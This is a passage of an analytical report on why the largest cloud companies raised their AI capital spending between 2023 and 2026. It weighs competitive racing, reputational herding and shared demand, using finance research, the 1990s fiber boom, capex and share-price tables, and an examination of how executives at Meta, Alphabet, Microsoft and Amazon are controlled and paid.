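Researchers have tried to separate these motives in other industries. *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, firms follow others that they think know more. In rivalry-based theories, they imitate to keep up with competitors or to limit the rivalry between them.

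Bustamante and Frésard (2017), in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?*, addressed the reflection problem with data on more than 6,000 listed US companies from 1996 to 2011. They needed something that would change a rival's investment without reflecting news the company already had. In their example, a furniture maker in Austin has a rival in Boston. Boston companies in unrelated businesses, such as footwear, tend to invest at the same times as the Boston furniture maker, plausibly because they all pick up the same local information. The Austin company doesn't have that information, but it can see what its rival builds. So they used the investment of unrelated companies near each rival to predict the rival's investment, and tested whether companies responded to the predicted part.

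When rivals' predicted investment rose by one standard deviation, a typical company's own investment rose by 3.7 percentage points of its fixed assets, or about 10% of the average investment rate. As a check, the analysis was repeated 1,000 times with randomly chosen companies from the same cities in place of the true rivals, and the average response was almost exactly zero.

The pattern of responses looked like learning. Companies smaller than their peers followed them, while larger companies showed no detectable response. Companies followed peers more when their products were less alike, the opposite of what shared demand would produce. Bustamante and Frésard also tested Scharfstein and Stein's herding theory directly. If managers copy to protect themselves, they should copy more where their pay depends on how they do compared with peers. The response did not differ significantly, and the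 estimate was smaller where pay seemed to depend on such comparisons.

That result is evidence against reputational herding in ordinary corporate investment, but it isn't decisive. The researchers inferred which companies used relative pay from how pay moved with peers' share prices, not from contracts. Also, an executive whose pay doesn't depend on her peers' performance can still lose her job if she fails when they don't.

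The findings are mixed for AI. Companies responded more in concentrated industries, and cloud computing is highly concentrated, but the largest companies in the study didn't seem to follow anyone, and the hyperscalers are among the largest in the world. On this evidence, a smaller cloud company would be more likely to copy. The method would be hard to reuse because Amazon and Microsoft are both based around Seattle, and Alphabet and Meta are both in Silicon Valley.

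Foucault and Frésard (2013), in *Learning from Peers' Stock Prices and Corporate Investment*, derived predictions that would hold only if managers were learning from their peers' share prices. In data on 7,521 US companies from 1996 to 2008, a one-standard-deviation rise in peers' valuations went with a 5.9-point rise in a company's investment rate, about 15% of the average. That correlation alone is weak evidence of learning, since managers and investors may see the same opportunities.

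Companies that went public provided a better test, because a company has no share price of its own before it lists. If its managers learn from peers' share prices, they should rely less on those prices after listing, whereas if they ignore share prices, listing should make no difference. Investment did become less sensitive to peers' valuations after companies listed. Foucault and Frésard found support for four other predictions of this kind, though they didn't claim to have measured a causal effect.

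The same reasoning could apply to Anthropic's sale of shares. If Anthropic has been learning from its rivals' valuations, it should follow them less once its own shares trade. If its executives are protecting their reputations, they should follow rivals more, because public investors will compare them with those rivals every quarter. One listing can't establish which motive explains the company's behavior.

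Investment cuts that look like panic can come from managers trying to learn from share prices. Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues (2019), in *Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment*, found that companies cut investment significantly when their peers' share prices fell for reasons unrelated to those peers' business prospects. Managers apparently couldn't tell misleading price movements from informative ones, and the losses reached even companies without severe conflicts between managers and shareholders. If AI shares fell and every hyperscaler then cut its budget, executives might be misreading the market rather than trying to avoid blame.

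### What happens to people who stand apart

Studies of individual careers give more direct evidence about the fear of blame. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), Chevalier and Ellison tracked 453 managers of US mutual funds that invested in growing companies, using data from 1992 to 1994. They counted a manager as terminated if he lost his fund and didn't move to a larger one, which happened to 15.5% of managers a year. They then tested whether unusual choices affected a manager's chance of termination, after accounting for his results.

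Fund managers who trailed the market were more likely to lose their jobs if their portfolios were unconventional, especially if they were young. Among 35-year-olds who did equally badly, a manager whose mix of industries was one standard deviation further than average from what similar funds held was 4.5 percentage points more likely to lose his job than one with a conventional mix. For 45-year-olds, the difference was 2.7 points. An unusual mix gave young managers who beat the market no extra job security, and may even have slightly raised their risk of losing their jobs. Younger managers did hold more conventional portfolios.

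This is good evidence that employers can punish a lone failure more than a shared one, and that people change their behavior in response. However, fund companies sell customers a particular style of investing, so a manager who strays from it may be breaking a promise as well as differing from other managers. A technology company's board has made no comparable promise to copy its rivals.

Graham (1999), in *Herding among Investment Newsletters*, studied analysts who could follow or depart from the recommendations of Value Line, a widely read investment service. They were more likely to follow it if they had a high reputation or low ability, or if analysts tended to receive similar information. Chevalier and Ellison, by contrast, found that the least established people conformed. The two results are compatible if age mainly reflects how much employers would learn from one more failure, and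 reputation reflects how much standing a person could lose. A celebrated chief executive whom the board could easily replace would then have the strongest reason to conform. Graham's result fits less well with Zwiebel's theory, in which the best-regarded managers are the freest to differ.

Chief executives are harder to study this way, because the traits that make their jobs secure also affect what they know. *Peer effects in investment* (2023) examines chief executives early in their tenure and treats peers as a source of information for managers who know little about a new investment. But new chief executives usually have less job security too, so if they copy their peers more, either lack of knowledge or job insecurity could explain it.

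Age has the same problem. *AI Investment and Firm Productivity* (2025) found that each additional year of a chief executive's age lowered a Japanese company's chance of investing in AI by 1.5 percentage points, while a technical education raised it by 22.3 points. If technically trained founders turned out to herd less in AI, their knowledge might explain it better than their job security.

### The fiber build-out of the 1990s

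The telecom boom allows the explanations to be compared against a known outcome. After a 1996 law opened American phone markets to more competition, Qwest, Level 3 and Williams built national fiber-optic networks to compete with those of AT&T, Sprint and WorldCom. Global Crossing laid undersea cables.

Dubach noted that the companies were using only 5% of their installed fiber by 2001, but that figure exaggerates the mistake. Digging a trench costs far more than adding strands of fiber to it, so a careful company would have laid many more strands than it needed at first. New equipment then let each strand carry many signals at once in different colors of light.

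The forecast that internet traffic would double every 100 days was a bigger problem. At that rate, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold in three years, compared with eightfold at the true rate of about one doubling a year. The 100-day figure had been roughly right in 1995 and 1996, and the US Commerce Department repeated it in 1998. It had few independent sources. Level 3's chief executive, James Crowe, had earlier run the company that owned UUNET, the WorldCom subsidiary behind much of the claim. When several builders presented similar forecasts, investors may have thought the forecasts confirmed each other, when the builders were mostly repeating the same claim.

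The shared forecast can explain why so many companies built at once, and pre-emption helps explain why they hurried. Once a cable is in the ground, its owner will cut prices almost to running costs rather than leave it idle. That should discourage others from building a second one, but too many companies still built. Qwest also sold strands in its network to WorldCom and two other carriers. A company trying to shut out its rivals would not normally do this, although a rival that buys strands may not dig its own trench.

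Managers' fear of blame explains less of the telecom boom. Qwest's founder, Philip Anschutz, controlled the company, and Global Crossing's founder, Gary Winnick, sold more than $700 million of shares before it collapsed, so both had reason to build whatever investors would pay for. The hired managers of AT&T and Sprint fit the herding theory better, because investors compared them with WorldCom, which was inflating its profits by recording ordinary costs as capital spending. But AT&T made its largest bets on cable television companies, so this pressure didn't simply lead it to copy its rivals.

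Global Crossing, Williams's telecom business and WorldCom all filed for bankruptcy in 2002. WorldCom's bankruptcy was the largest in US history at the time, and the company's chief executive went to prison for fraud. Other executives kept their careers. Crowe ran Level 3 until 2013, and Howard Janzen, who had led Williams's telecom business, was running a division of Sprint within about a year of its bankruptcy. Their careers fit the idea that failing together protects reputations, but they don't show that either man built fiber for that reason.

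A mistaken forecast and easy money therefore explain more of the fiber boom than fear of blame does. The end of the boom adds little evidence, because lenders withdrew from the whole industry in 2001 and companies had to stop building at about the same time, whether they had been racing, herding or following a mistaken forecast.

### Few companies and shared shocks

Data on AI spending have the same weakness. Four hyperscalers over the 15 quarters from early 2023 to the third quarter of 2026 provide 60 observations. But a new model, a chip shortage or a rise in memory prices affects all four companies at once, so each quarter is closer to one independent observation than to four.

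Comparisons between executives are weaker still, because Meta is the only one of the four companies with its founder in charge. If Meta followed its peers the least, that would fit the theory that secure executives can ignore the crowd, but a random ranking would give the same result one time in four.

Unlike the other technology giants, Apple didn't sharply raise its AI capital spending after 2023, and Yu and colleagues identified it as a possible comparison. But Apple doesn't help tell racing, herding and shared demand apart, because each would explain its spending. Apple doesn't rent computing to other businesses, so it has no cloud orders to fill and no cloud customers to lose, and investors have less reason to judge it by its data centers.

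Larger samples bring in companies whose decisions are less relevant. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) found that companies with greater exposure to AI in September 2025 later raised capital spending faster, even after controlling for industry. They may have had better opportunities, or their investors may have expected them to spend. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) studied whether institutional investors were becoming more alike by comparing each one with the average of the others. This prevents an investor from appearing to follow itself, but it doesn't remove trends that affect everyone, and the paper calls its causal evidence "suggestive". With four hyperscalers, the same method would also compare each company with only three others.

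The most useful events would affect only one company, such as a construction delay or the sudden replacement of a chief executive. One such event occurred in October 2026, when late deliveries lowered Microsoft's spending forecast by $5 billion, but that change is too small for anyone to detect a response among its rivals.

Manski concluded that researchers could not draw strong conclusions from behavior alone, and that they also needed experiments and people's own accounts of why they acted. For AI investment, researchers could show directors and corporate planners an invented proposal for a data center and randomly vary whether a rival has built one, whether that rival competes for the same customers, and whether outsiders will learn of the decision. People may take more risks in a questionnaire than they would when spending $50 billion, so internal planning documents would be better evidence.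 If a company's own forecast showed a loss even after counting the customers it would lose by waiting, and the chief executive ordered the data center anyway, neither shared demand nor a race could explain the decision, though vanity or private optimism still might.

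## What capital expenditure shows, 2023 to 2026

Four hyperscalers are too few for a convincing statistical test, but on several occasions one company did something the others didn't. Their quarterly reports and forecasts show roughly when each company changed its plans and what reason its executives gave.

### How much the four companies spend

The figures below for 2023 to 2025 come from the companies' own reports. The 2026 figures are forecasts as of October, which Fitzgerald collected.

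| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $52.7 billion | $83.0 billion | $131.8 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $32.3 billion | $52.5 billion | $91.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $41.2 billion | $75.6 billion | $118.0 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $28.1 billion | $39.2 billion | $72.2 billion | $135–145 billion |
| **Total** | **$154 billion** | **$250 billion** | **$413 billion** | **$720–740 billion** |

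The companies' combined capital spending rose 62% in 2024 and 65% in 2025, and it will rise by 74% to 79% in 2026 if they meet their forecasts. They measure this spending slightly differently. Microsoft and Meta count some leases, for example, and Amazon's total includes warehouses as well as data centers, but these differences are small next to the growth.

Spending has also grown much faster than sales. The four companies spent 12% of their revenue on capital projects in 2023 and 25% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent 40% and Microsoft 49%. Yu and colleagues found a median of about 4% for large US companies between 2016 and 2025. They also found no significant link between how deeply a company had adopted AI and how much it invested, so the surge hasn't spread to every company that uses AI.

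In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies together spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon and Alphabet more than doubled their spending, and Meta's rose 80%. Microsoft's rose only about 30%, to the $45.2 billion reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

A shared rise fits all three explanations, so the differences between companies are more useful, but they are only weak evidence of copying. In 2024 Microsoft's spending grew fastest, by 83%, and Meta's grew slowest, by 40%. In 2025 Meta's grew fastest and Microsoft's slowest. This reversal could mean that companies that had fallen behind were copying their rivals to catch up, but a company's spending often grows more slowly the year after a large round of purchases, whatever its rivals do. The pattern also didn't last, because Meta's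 and Alphabet's spending grew fastest in 2025 and is growing fastest again in 2026.

A company's position in AI doesn't explain much of its spending either. Meta sped up its spending after its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. Alphabet is more than doubling its spending after Gemini overtook ChatGPT on several benchmarks. In the race models, a firm's effort depends on whether it is ahead or behind, so they don't easily explain why a laggard and a leader both accelerated. The two companies could still be close enough that each hopes to win. Growing cloud orders are a simpler explanation for Alphabet, but Meta has no comparable orders.

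### Spending more cash than comes in

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026. More than half of that drop came in the last three months. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft told investors in July that it expected its free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027.

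Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative for the first time in the company's history in the second quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. In the third quarter, its capital spending equaled 121% of the cash from its operations, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. It sold $12.4 billion of stock that quarter and borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes. In June it had announced that it was raising $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, Gerut reported. Its long-term debt was nearly six times as large as a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026).

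A company that pays for data centers out of its own cash can ignore investors who think it is overspending. Alphabet can no longer ignore them entirely, because it needs investors to buy its new shares and bonds. Investors have kept buying, so at least some still think the spending is worthwhile.

Capital spending is also only part of what Alphabet has promised to pay. At the end of September 2026, it had $924 billion in purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet started. Together these equal more than five years of capital spending at the 2026 rate, and some run past 2031, Rijo noted. Three months earlier, Fortune had put Alphabet's purchase commitments and other obligations at more than $800 billion. If that figure covers the same items as the September total, commitments grew by as much as a third in a quarter when capital spending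 grew 14%.

This counts against one version of reputational herding. An executive who wanted to look committed, but privately doubted that the company would recover the money, would announce a large budget for the year and avoid contracts that last into the 2030s. Alphabet's commitments under such contracts are less conspicuous than its annual budget but are growing faster. The contracts fit the other two explanations equally well. Some secure supplies that Alphabet will resell to cloud customers, which is a response to demand, but securing scarce chips and electricity early also keeps them from rivals.

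Every company that has spoken about 2027 expects to spend more. Amazon said "meaningfully more" and Alphabet said its spending would increase significantly. Gerut reports that Alphabet is expected to spend about $300 billion, though the company has put off giving details until its next results. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them unless the industry seriously slows down. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine cloud providers, including Oracle and four Chinese companies, will spend more than $1.5 trillion, up from $957 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

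They may not manage to spend that much. To reach even the bottom of its 2026 range, Alphabet has to spend $63 billion in the fourth quarter, 23% more than in its record third quarter. Meta has to spend $49 billion, or 41% more. If either falls short, the cause could be late deliveries rather than a decision to spend less.

### Who moved first

The next table shows how the companies revised their forecasts. Microsoft isn't in the 2025 rows because it was then forecasting by fiscal year, which ends in June. Its first figure for 2026 is Fitzgerald's estimate.

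| Date and year forecast | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, for 2025 | About $100 billion | $75 billion | $60–65 billion | |
| July 2025, for 2025 | About $118 billion | $85 billion | $66–72 billion | |
| October 2025, for 2025 | About $125 billion | $91–93 billion | $70–72 billion | |
| Early 2026, for 2026 | $200 billion | $175–185 billion | $115–135 billion | Over $140 billion (estimate) |
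| July 2026, for 2026 | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $130–145 billion | $175 billion |
| October 2026, for 2026 | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion | $170 billion |

Which company appears to lead in these revisions depends largely on the reporting calendar. Microsoft announced its results on January 28, 2026, a week before Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). In July, Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, spoke a week before Microsoft's executives did. In October, both companies reported on the same day.

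Companies plan data centers so far ahead that a real response to a rival would appear only after they had all revised their spending forecasts again. Most of the companies also raised their forecasts in most reporting seasons, so a researcher who searched the three months before each announcement would nearly always find a rival's increase, even if the companies ignored each other.

Meta and Alphabet both warned investors on the same day in October 2025 that spending would rise a lot in 2026, and Alphabet promised details with its next results, according to Moomoo's summary of the call. Meta announced its 2026 range in late January, Alphabet announced a near-doubling of its spending a week later, and Amazon followed with $200 billion the next day. Because the warnings came first, neither Meta's increase nor Alphabet's can have been a reaction to the other's announcement in January or February,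 even though the sequence looks like a bidding war.

The start of 2025 is more informative because doubts about AI spending had spread. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to have needed much less computing than its American rivals. Investors wondered whether anyone needed so many chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Companies that were building only because others seemed to know something should have cut back quickly. Instead, Meta confirmed its $60–65 billion plan that week, and within another ten days Alphabet and Amazon had announced large increases. This is evidence against an informational cascade. It doesn't separate the other explanations, because neither companies with plenty of orders nor executives afraid of cutting alone had a reason to cut.

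### How much of the increase is higher prices

Between January and October 2026, the four companies' combined forecast for the year rose from about $640 billion to $720–740 billion. Some of that increase pays for higher component prices rather than extra computing. In April Microsoft said it would spend about $190 billion during the year, about $25 billion of it because components cost more. Amazon's forecast rose by $20 billion, the same amount that higher component prices had added to its plans.

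Microsoft's figure then fell to $175 billion in July because the company changed its accounting, raising the assumed life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. Accountants treat a lease much like a purchase if it covers most of a building's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's leases will now count as rent, which isn't part of capex. Microsoft said its plans were otherwise unchanged.

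With that $15 billion added back, the four companies' forecasts rose by roughly $95 billion to $115 billion between January and October. The $45 billion of higher component prices at Microsoft and Amazon makes up about 40% to 47% of the increase. The calculation is rough because Microsoft's starting figure is an outside estimate and Alphabet and Meta probably paid higher prices too.

Prices could matter even more in 2027. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion, while the number of servers shipped rises by only about 36%. Revenue per server would rise by about 40%. Part of that increase comes from newer systems that do more work, but TrendForce also blames shortages, especially of memory.

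Higher prices can also make one company appear to follow another. If Alphabet's orders push up the price of memory, Amazon's capital spending rises even if Amazon buys what it had planned.

Companies' responses to higher prices are more revealing. Component costs raised Amazon's budget by 10% and Microsoft's by about 15%, and neither company announced plans to buy less. In the earlier example of a $50 million data center, a 10% increase in cost would turn a gain of $2.3 million into a loss of $2.7 million, so a company with margins that thin should cancel the project. Amazon and Microsoft must have expected much better returns, thought they could pass the cost on to customers, or had a reason to build that didn't depend on the project's own profits. Microsoft said it remained confident in its returns because of stronger signs of demand. Its explanation is plausible because customers will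 also pay more for computing during a shortage.

### Apple's small budget

Apple spent $11.0 billion on capital projects in its 2023 fiscal year, $9.4 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion, or about 3% of its revenue, in 2025. In January 2026 it agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini instead of building a frontier model of its own. Yu and colleagues write that Apple is widely seen as lagging its peers in AI. They gave every "Magnificent Seven" technology company except Apple their top score for AI adoption.

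Apple has no cloud customers, so its restraint reveals little about why the others spend, but its share price gives some evidence of how investors treated a company that held back. Apple's shares rose about 9% in 2025, compared with about 5% for Amazon, which spent ten times as much, 13% for Meta, 15% for Microsoft and 65% for Alphabet. Share prices depend on much more than AI, so this comparison can't show that spending was a mistake. But if investors had been punishing companies for staying out, Apple's shares should have done worse than all the others. Apple's example could have reassured an executive who feared an immediate penalty for a small AI budget.

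### Microsoft's retreat and return

Of the big AI spenders, Microsoft has come closest to cutting back. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that it had canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two data center operators. In March they reported that it had also abandoned projects in the US and Europe that would have used about two gigawatts. They linked the cutbacks mainly to Microsoft's decision not to supply more computing for training OpenAI's models. Microsoft replied that it might slow construction in some places but still planned to spend more than $80 billion in the fiscal year to June, and it ultimately spent $88 billion.

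Investors hardly reacted to the first report, and Microsoft's shares fell about 1% that day. TD Cowen said that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity Microsoft gave up. In April Alphabet kept its forecast for the year at $75 billion, and Meta raised its own to $64–72 billion. If executives had privately wanted to spend less and were waiting for someone else to go first, Microsoft's retreat was an opportunity. None of them took it. This is evidence against herding, but not strong evidence, because Microsoft was still increasing its total spending, which gave them little excuse to cut theirs. Shared demand would explain the response, and so would a race in which companies see a rival's retreat as a chance to gain ground.

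Microsoft changed direction within months. In October 2025 its finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend," according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). The company had forecast about $30 billion of capital spending for the quarter but spent $34.9 billion. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, planned to increase AI capacity by 80% in the fiscal year and nearly double its data center footprint over two years.

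Hood could have meant that Microsoft was behind its customers' orders or behind its rivals, and both would have been true. Microsoft couldn't meet the demand for Azure, and OpenAI had meanwhile promised about $300 billion to Oracle, which suggests how much business a cloud company can lose by holding back. However, OpenAI signed its $250 billion Azure contract that same month, so Microsoft had not lost it as a customer by being cautious.

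Microsoft's episode matters to the herding explanation because it is a rare case of a large company holding back alone and then admitting it had built too little. Neither Nadella nor Hood lost their job over it. That doesn't show they had nothing to fear, since Microsoft held back only briefly and then spent heavily to make up for it. An executive worried about her reputation might have reversed course just as quickly.

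Microsoft's $5 billion forecast cut in October 2026 looks much less like a decision. In July it had expected to spend over $50 billion in the third quarter, but it spent $45.2 billion. The cut roughly matched that shortfall, so its plans for the fourth quarter hardly changed. Hood said that some contracts for computing from outside suppliers had slipped into the first half of 2027 and that spending would then grow faster, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reported that satellite images of the suppliers' building sites helped confirm the delays.

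Some doubt remains, because Microsoft was also reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies, and a less enthusiastic buyer might welcome a delay. Shares in three such companies, CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren, fell after the announcement (Scott, 2026, *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $5.5B Capex Miss Hammers Neocloud Shares*). But an involuntary cut can't show whether Microsoft was racing, herding or meeting demand, and none of these explanations predicts that rivals would copy it.

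### What investors did when companies spent more

Investors used to reward technology companies for announcing more AI spending. By February 2026, such announcements were pushing share prices down, a Bank of America strategist told Axios (*Investors are falling out of love with AI*). In the bank's survey that month, a record 35% of fund managers said companies were investing too much.

The table gives the main reactions. The October 2025 figures come from Kahn's *AI bubble talk grips the market. The C-suite?* (2025), and the last figure comes from EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026).

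| Date | Company | News about spending | Share price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Meta | A larger increase in 2026 | Down 9% before trading opened |
| October 2025 | Microsoft | More growth than analysts expected | Down |
| October 2025 | Alphabet | 2025 forecast raised to $91–93 billion | Up |
| January 2026 | Microsoft | Quarterly spending up 65% in a year | Down nearly 9% by mid-February |
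| February 2026 | Amazon | $200 billion planned for 2026 | Down nearly 16% within weeks |
| July 2026 | Alphabet | Warning of much higher spending in 2027 | Down nearly 7% |
| July 2026 | Microsoft | Underlying plans unchanged | Up 9% after hours |
| October 2026 | Alphabet | 2026 forecast unchanged, 2027 warning repeated | Down 12.6% |

Companies announce their spending together with their profits, so these share price movements are hard to interpret. When Alphabet's shares fell in October 2026, The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026) gave as a main reason that search revenue had grown 12%, when analysts had expected 15%. Alphabet had also spent $51.4 billion during the quarter, less than the $55.1 billion analysts expected. Investors can't have been reacting to unexpectedly high spending that quarter, though they may have disliked the negative cash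 flow and the plans for 2027.

In July 2026, Alphabet's shares fell after it reported that cloud revenue had grown 82%. A week later, Microsoft reported that Azure revenue had grown 43%, and its shares rose. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026), investors were probably relieved that Microsoft, unlike some of its rivals, hadn't raised its spending plans. But Microsoft had also beaten profit forecasts, and expectations may have been low, since its shares were still down 19% for the year after the rise.

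Even with these complications, investors clearly became less willing to reward spending, while the companies kept raising their forecasts. Amazon's shares lost nearly a sixth of their value after it announced a $200 billion budget, yet by July it had raised the budget to $220 billion. This counts against the simplest kind of herding, in which executives do whatever the stock market currently favors, as Brandenburger and Polak's model suggests they might. Such executives would have announced cuts in 2026. The hyperscalers also differed from the companies studied by Dessaint and colleagues, which cut investment when their peers' shares fell. The hyperscalers seem to have trusted their own information more than the market's, as a company with a long list of orders reasonably would.

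Fear of later blame can keep a chief executive spending even when her company's share price falls. Suppose the one with the $50 billion decision expects her shares to drop 10% if she builds. Her rivals' shares are dropping for the same reason, so her board has little cause to single her out. If she cancels, her shares may jump tomorrow, but if AI turns out to be very profitable, in three years her directors will ask why hers was the only company without enough computing capacity, and few will remember the jump. The investors who complain about spending today may well be among those who blame her then. In the earlier example of two managers, she would keep copying her rival until she put the chance of strong demand below about 12%, and a bad week in the market wouldn't lower her estimate that far.

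Her own shares complicate this. If she owns $300 million of them, a lasting 10% fall costs her $30 million, which may matter more to her than avoiding blame. The loss matters much less if she thinks the price will recover, but then she must think investors are wrong about the spending. In that case, she is probably building because she expects the data center to pay off, either through ordinary demand or by keeping her company in the race.

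## Whether the decision-makers have reputations to protect

How much an executive has to fear blame depends on who can dismiss her and how much of the company she owns. The people making the largest AI investments differ widely on both. Nobody can outvote Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, whereas OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive

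The founders of Meta and Alphabet hold shares with ten votes each, while other investors' shares have one vote or none. The voting figures below come from Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) and Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

| Company | Chief executive | Who controls the votes | Does his pay depend on how other companies' shares do? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
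| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, founder | Zuckerberg, with 60.8% | No |
| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai, hired | Larry Page (27.4%) and Sergey Brin (25.3%), the founders | Yes |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, hired | Nobody | Partly |
| Amazon | Andy Jassy, hired | Nobody | No |

Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes with about 13.5% of its shares. According to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI*, shareholders rejected a slate of proposals from outside investors at the company's 2026 meeting, but his votes alone could have defeated any of them. Nobody can remove him if he orders a data center that loses money.

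In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a manager can hide a bad forecast from her employers by copying other managers. Pichai needs the support of Page and Brin, who sit on Alphabet's board and are also employees. They can ask what Google's planners predicted, so Pichai has less to gain from hiding a bad forecast this way.

Nadella and Jassy are closer to the managers in the theory. Nadella is also Microsoft's chairman (Microsoft, 2025), but outside investors own nearly all of the company. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, is its executive chair and had roughly a tenth of the votes in 2025. Both boards could replace their chief executive without a founder's permission. Nadella's long record of success probably protects his job, which in Zwiebel's theory leaves him free to differ from his peers. Microsoft's retreat from some data center projects in early 2025 fits that prediction.

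The labs have unusual boards. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation has appointed the company's directors and can remove them. The 2023 board had similar power and used it to fire CEO Sam Altman, for reasons that had little to do with spending. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave. Altman got his job back, and most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats. So his job depends at least as much on his staff as on the formal rules.

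Under rules that Anthropic published in 2023, a trust whose members own no shares in the company would eventually choose most of its directors. The trust had a duty under the rules to consider the company's public mission as well as its profits. Directors chosen this way might blame Amodei for expanding too fast as readily as for falling behind, so fear of blame wouldn't necessarily push him to match his rivals' spending.

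### Pay that depends on other companies

If companies were spending on AI because their boards compare executives with peers, as Zwiebel's theory suggests, executives' pay should depend on how their companies perform relative to other AI companies.

Meta looks at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and other companies when deciding how much to pay its executives, but doesn't rank their results against those of executives there. Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and no bonus or new shares. In 2025 his four most senior colleagues were granted shares worth $20 million to $22 million each, which they receive over four years if they stay. Directors used their judgment to set these executives' bonuses, without numerical targets. They counted the rebuilding of Meta's AI program in the executives' favor, which rewards commitment to AI but doesn't require them to copy other companies.

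Jassy's main award, from 2021, pays out in shares over ten years as long as he stays at Amazon.

Pichai's pay depends in part on how Alphabet's shareholder return ranks among the S&P 100, an index of large US companies. In March 2026 he received two awards, each with a target value of $63 million, that will pay more the higher Alphabet ranks. His previous award of this kind covered 2023 to 2025, when Alphabet ranked above about 93% of those companies. He earned twice his target, or shares worth about $450 million.

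But most S&P 100 companies are businesses such as banks, drugmakers and retailers. If AI shares collapsed, Alphabet would drop in the ranking along with Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and Pichai would lose money even though his closest rivals had made the same mistake. In 2022, Alphabet's shares and an index of internet companies both lost about 39%. Alphabet ranked at the 14th percentile of the S&P 100 that year, and the scale for Pichai's new award starts at the 25th. His contract therefore gives him little protection if Alphabet fails alongside other AI companies.

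Windows Central reported that Nadella received $96.5 million for the year to June 2025, about $84 million of it in stock. According to Fintool, a financial data service, Microsoft first scores his stock awards on business results, then adjusts them for how its shareholder return compares with other companies'. For the three years to June 2025, the business score was 107.68%. Microsoft's return ranked at the 80th percentile, so it multiplied that score by 1.5.

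Azure and Microsoft's other cloud products account for 70% of the business score in Nadella's 2025 award. When customers are waiting for capacity, this gives him a personal reason to build more, regardless of what Amazon does. An outsider could easily mistake this expansion for copying.

These contracts offer little support for Zwiebel's explanation, though directors could still compare AI companies informally when deciding whom to dismiss. Even dismissal might not cost an executive much money. Alphabet estimated that its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, would have received shares worth $123 million if it had dismissed him without cause at the end of 2025. An executive with that much protection has more reason to worry about his standing than about his income.

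### Can a founder herd?

Zuckerberg is the hardest case to explain by herding. He can't lose his job, and he bears about 13.5% of Meta's losses. If Meta wasted $200 billion, he would lose about $27 billion.

He has also been willing to fail alone. He renamed the company in 2021 to reflect a bet on virtual worlds and kept funding that bet in 2022 while Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value. Few other companies followed. Someone who badly wanted to blend in would have closed Reality Labs, the division responsible, years ago, but it still accounted for 18% of Meta's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion.

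A founder still needs other people, particularly researchers, who want to work where they will have enough chips. A lab that loses them will build worse models, and the threatened walkout at OpenAI shows how much power they can have. But if Zuckerberg builds a data center to stop researchers from joining a rival, he is protecting Meta's ability to compete. That counts as a competitive gain from building, even if researchers judge a lab partly by how big its plans sound.

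The same is mostly true of the fear of missing another shift in technology. Meta never owned a major phone operating system, so it depends on Apple and Google to reach people on their phones. When Apple restricted the tracking of iPhone users in 2021, Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in sales the following year. Wanting to avoid such dependence again is a competitive motive. A founder might also overestimate the danger because the earlier mistake still bothers him, but he would have that bias even if nobody else were watching.

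Share prices can put pressure on a founder too. Meta pays its senior people largely in shares, so a long fall in the price makes them more expensive to keep. But that pressure doesn't explain the spending in 2026, because by then investors were often selling when companies announced bigger budgets. Similarly, executives at a conference in Riyadh in October 2025 seemed to Kahn to care little about the market's reaction to AI spending. Many of them ran companies that buy AI rather than build it, so this is weak evidence about the hyperscalers.

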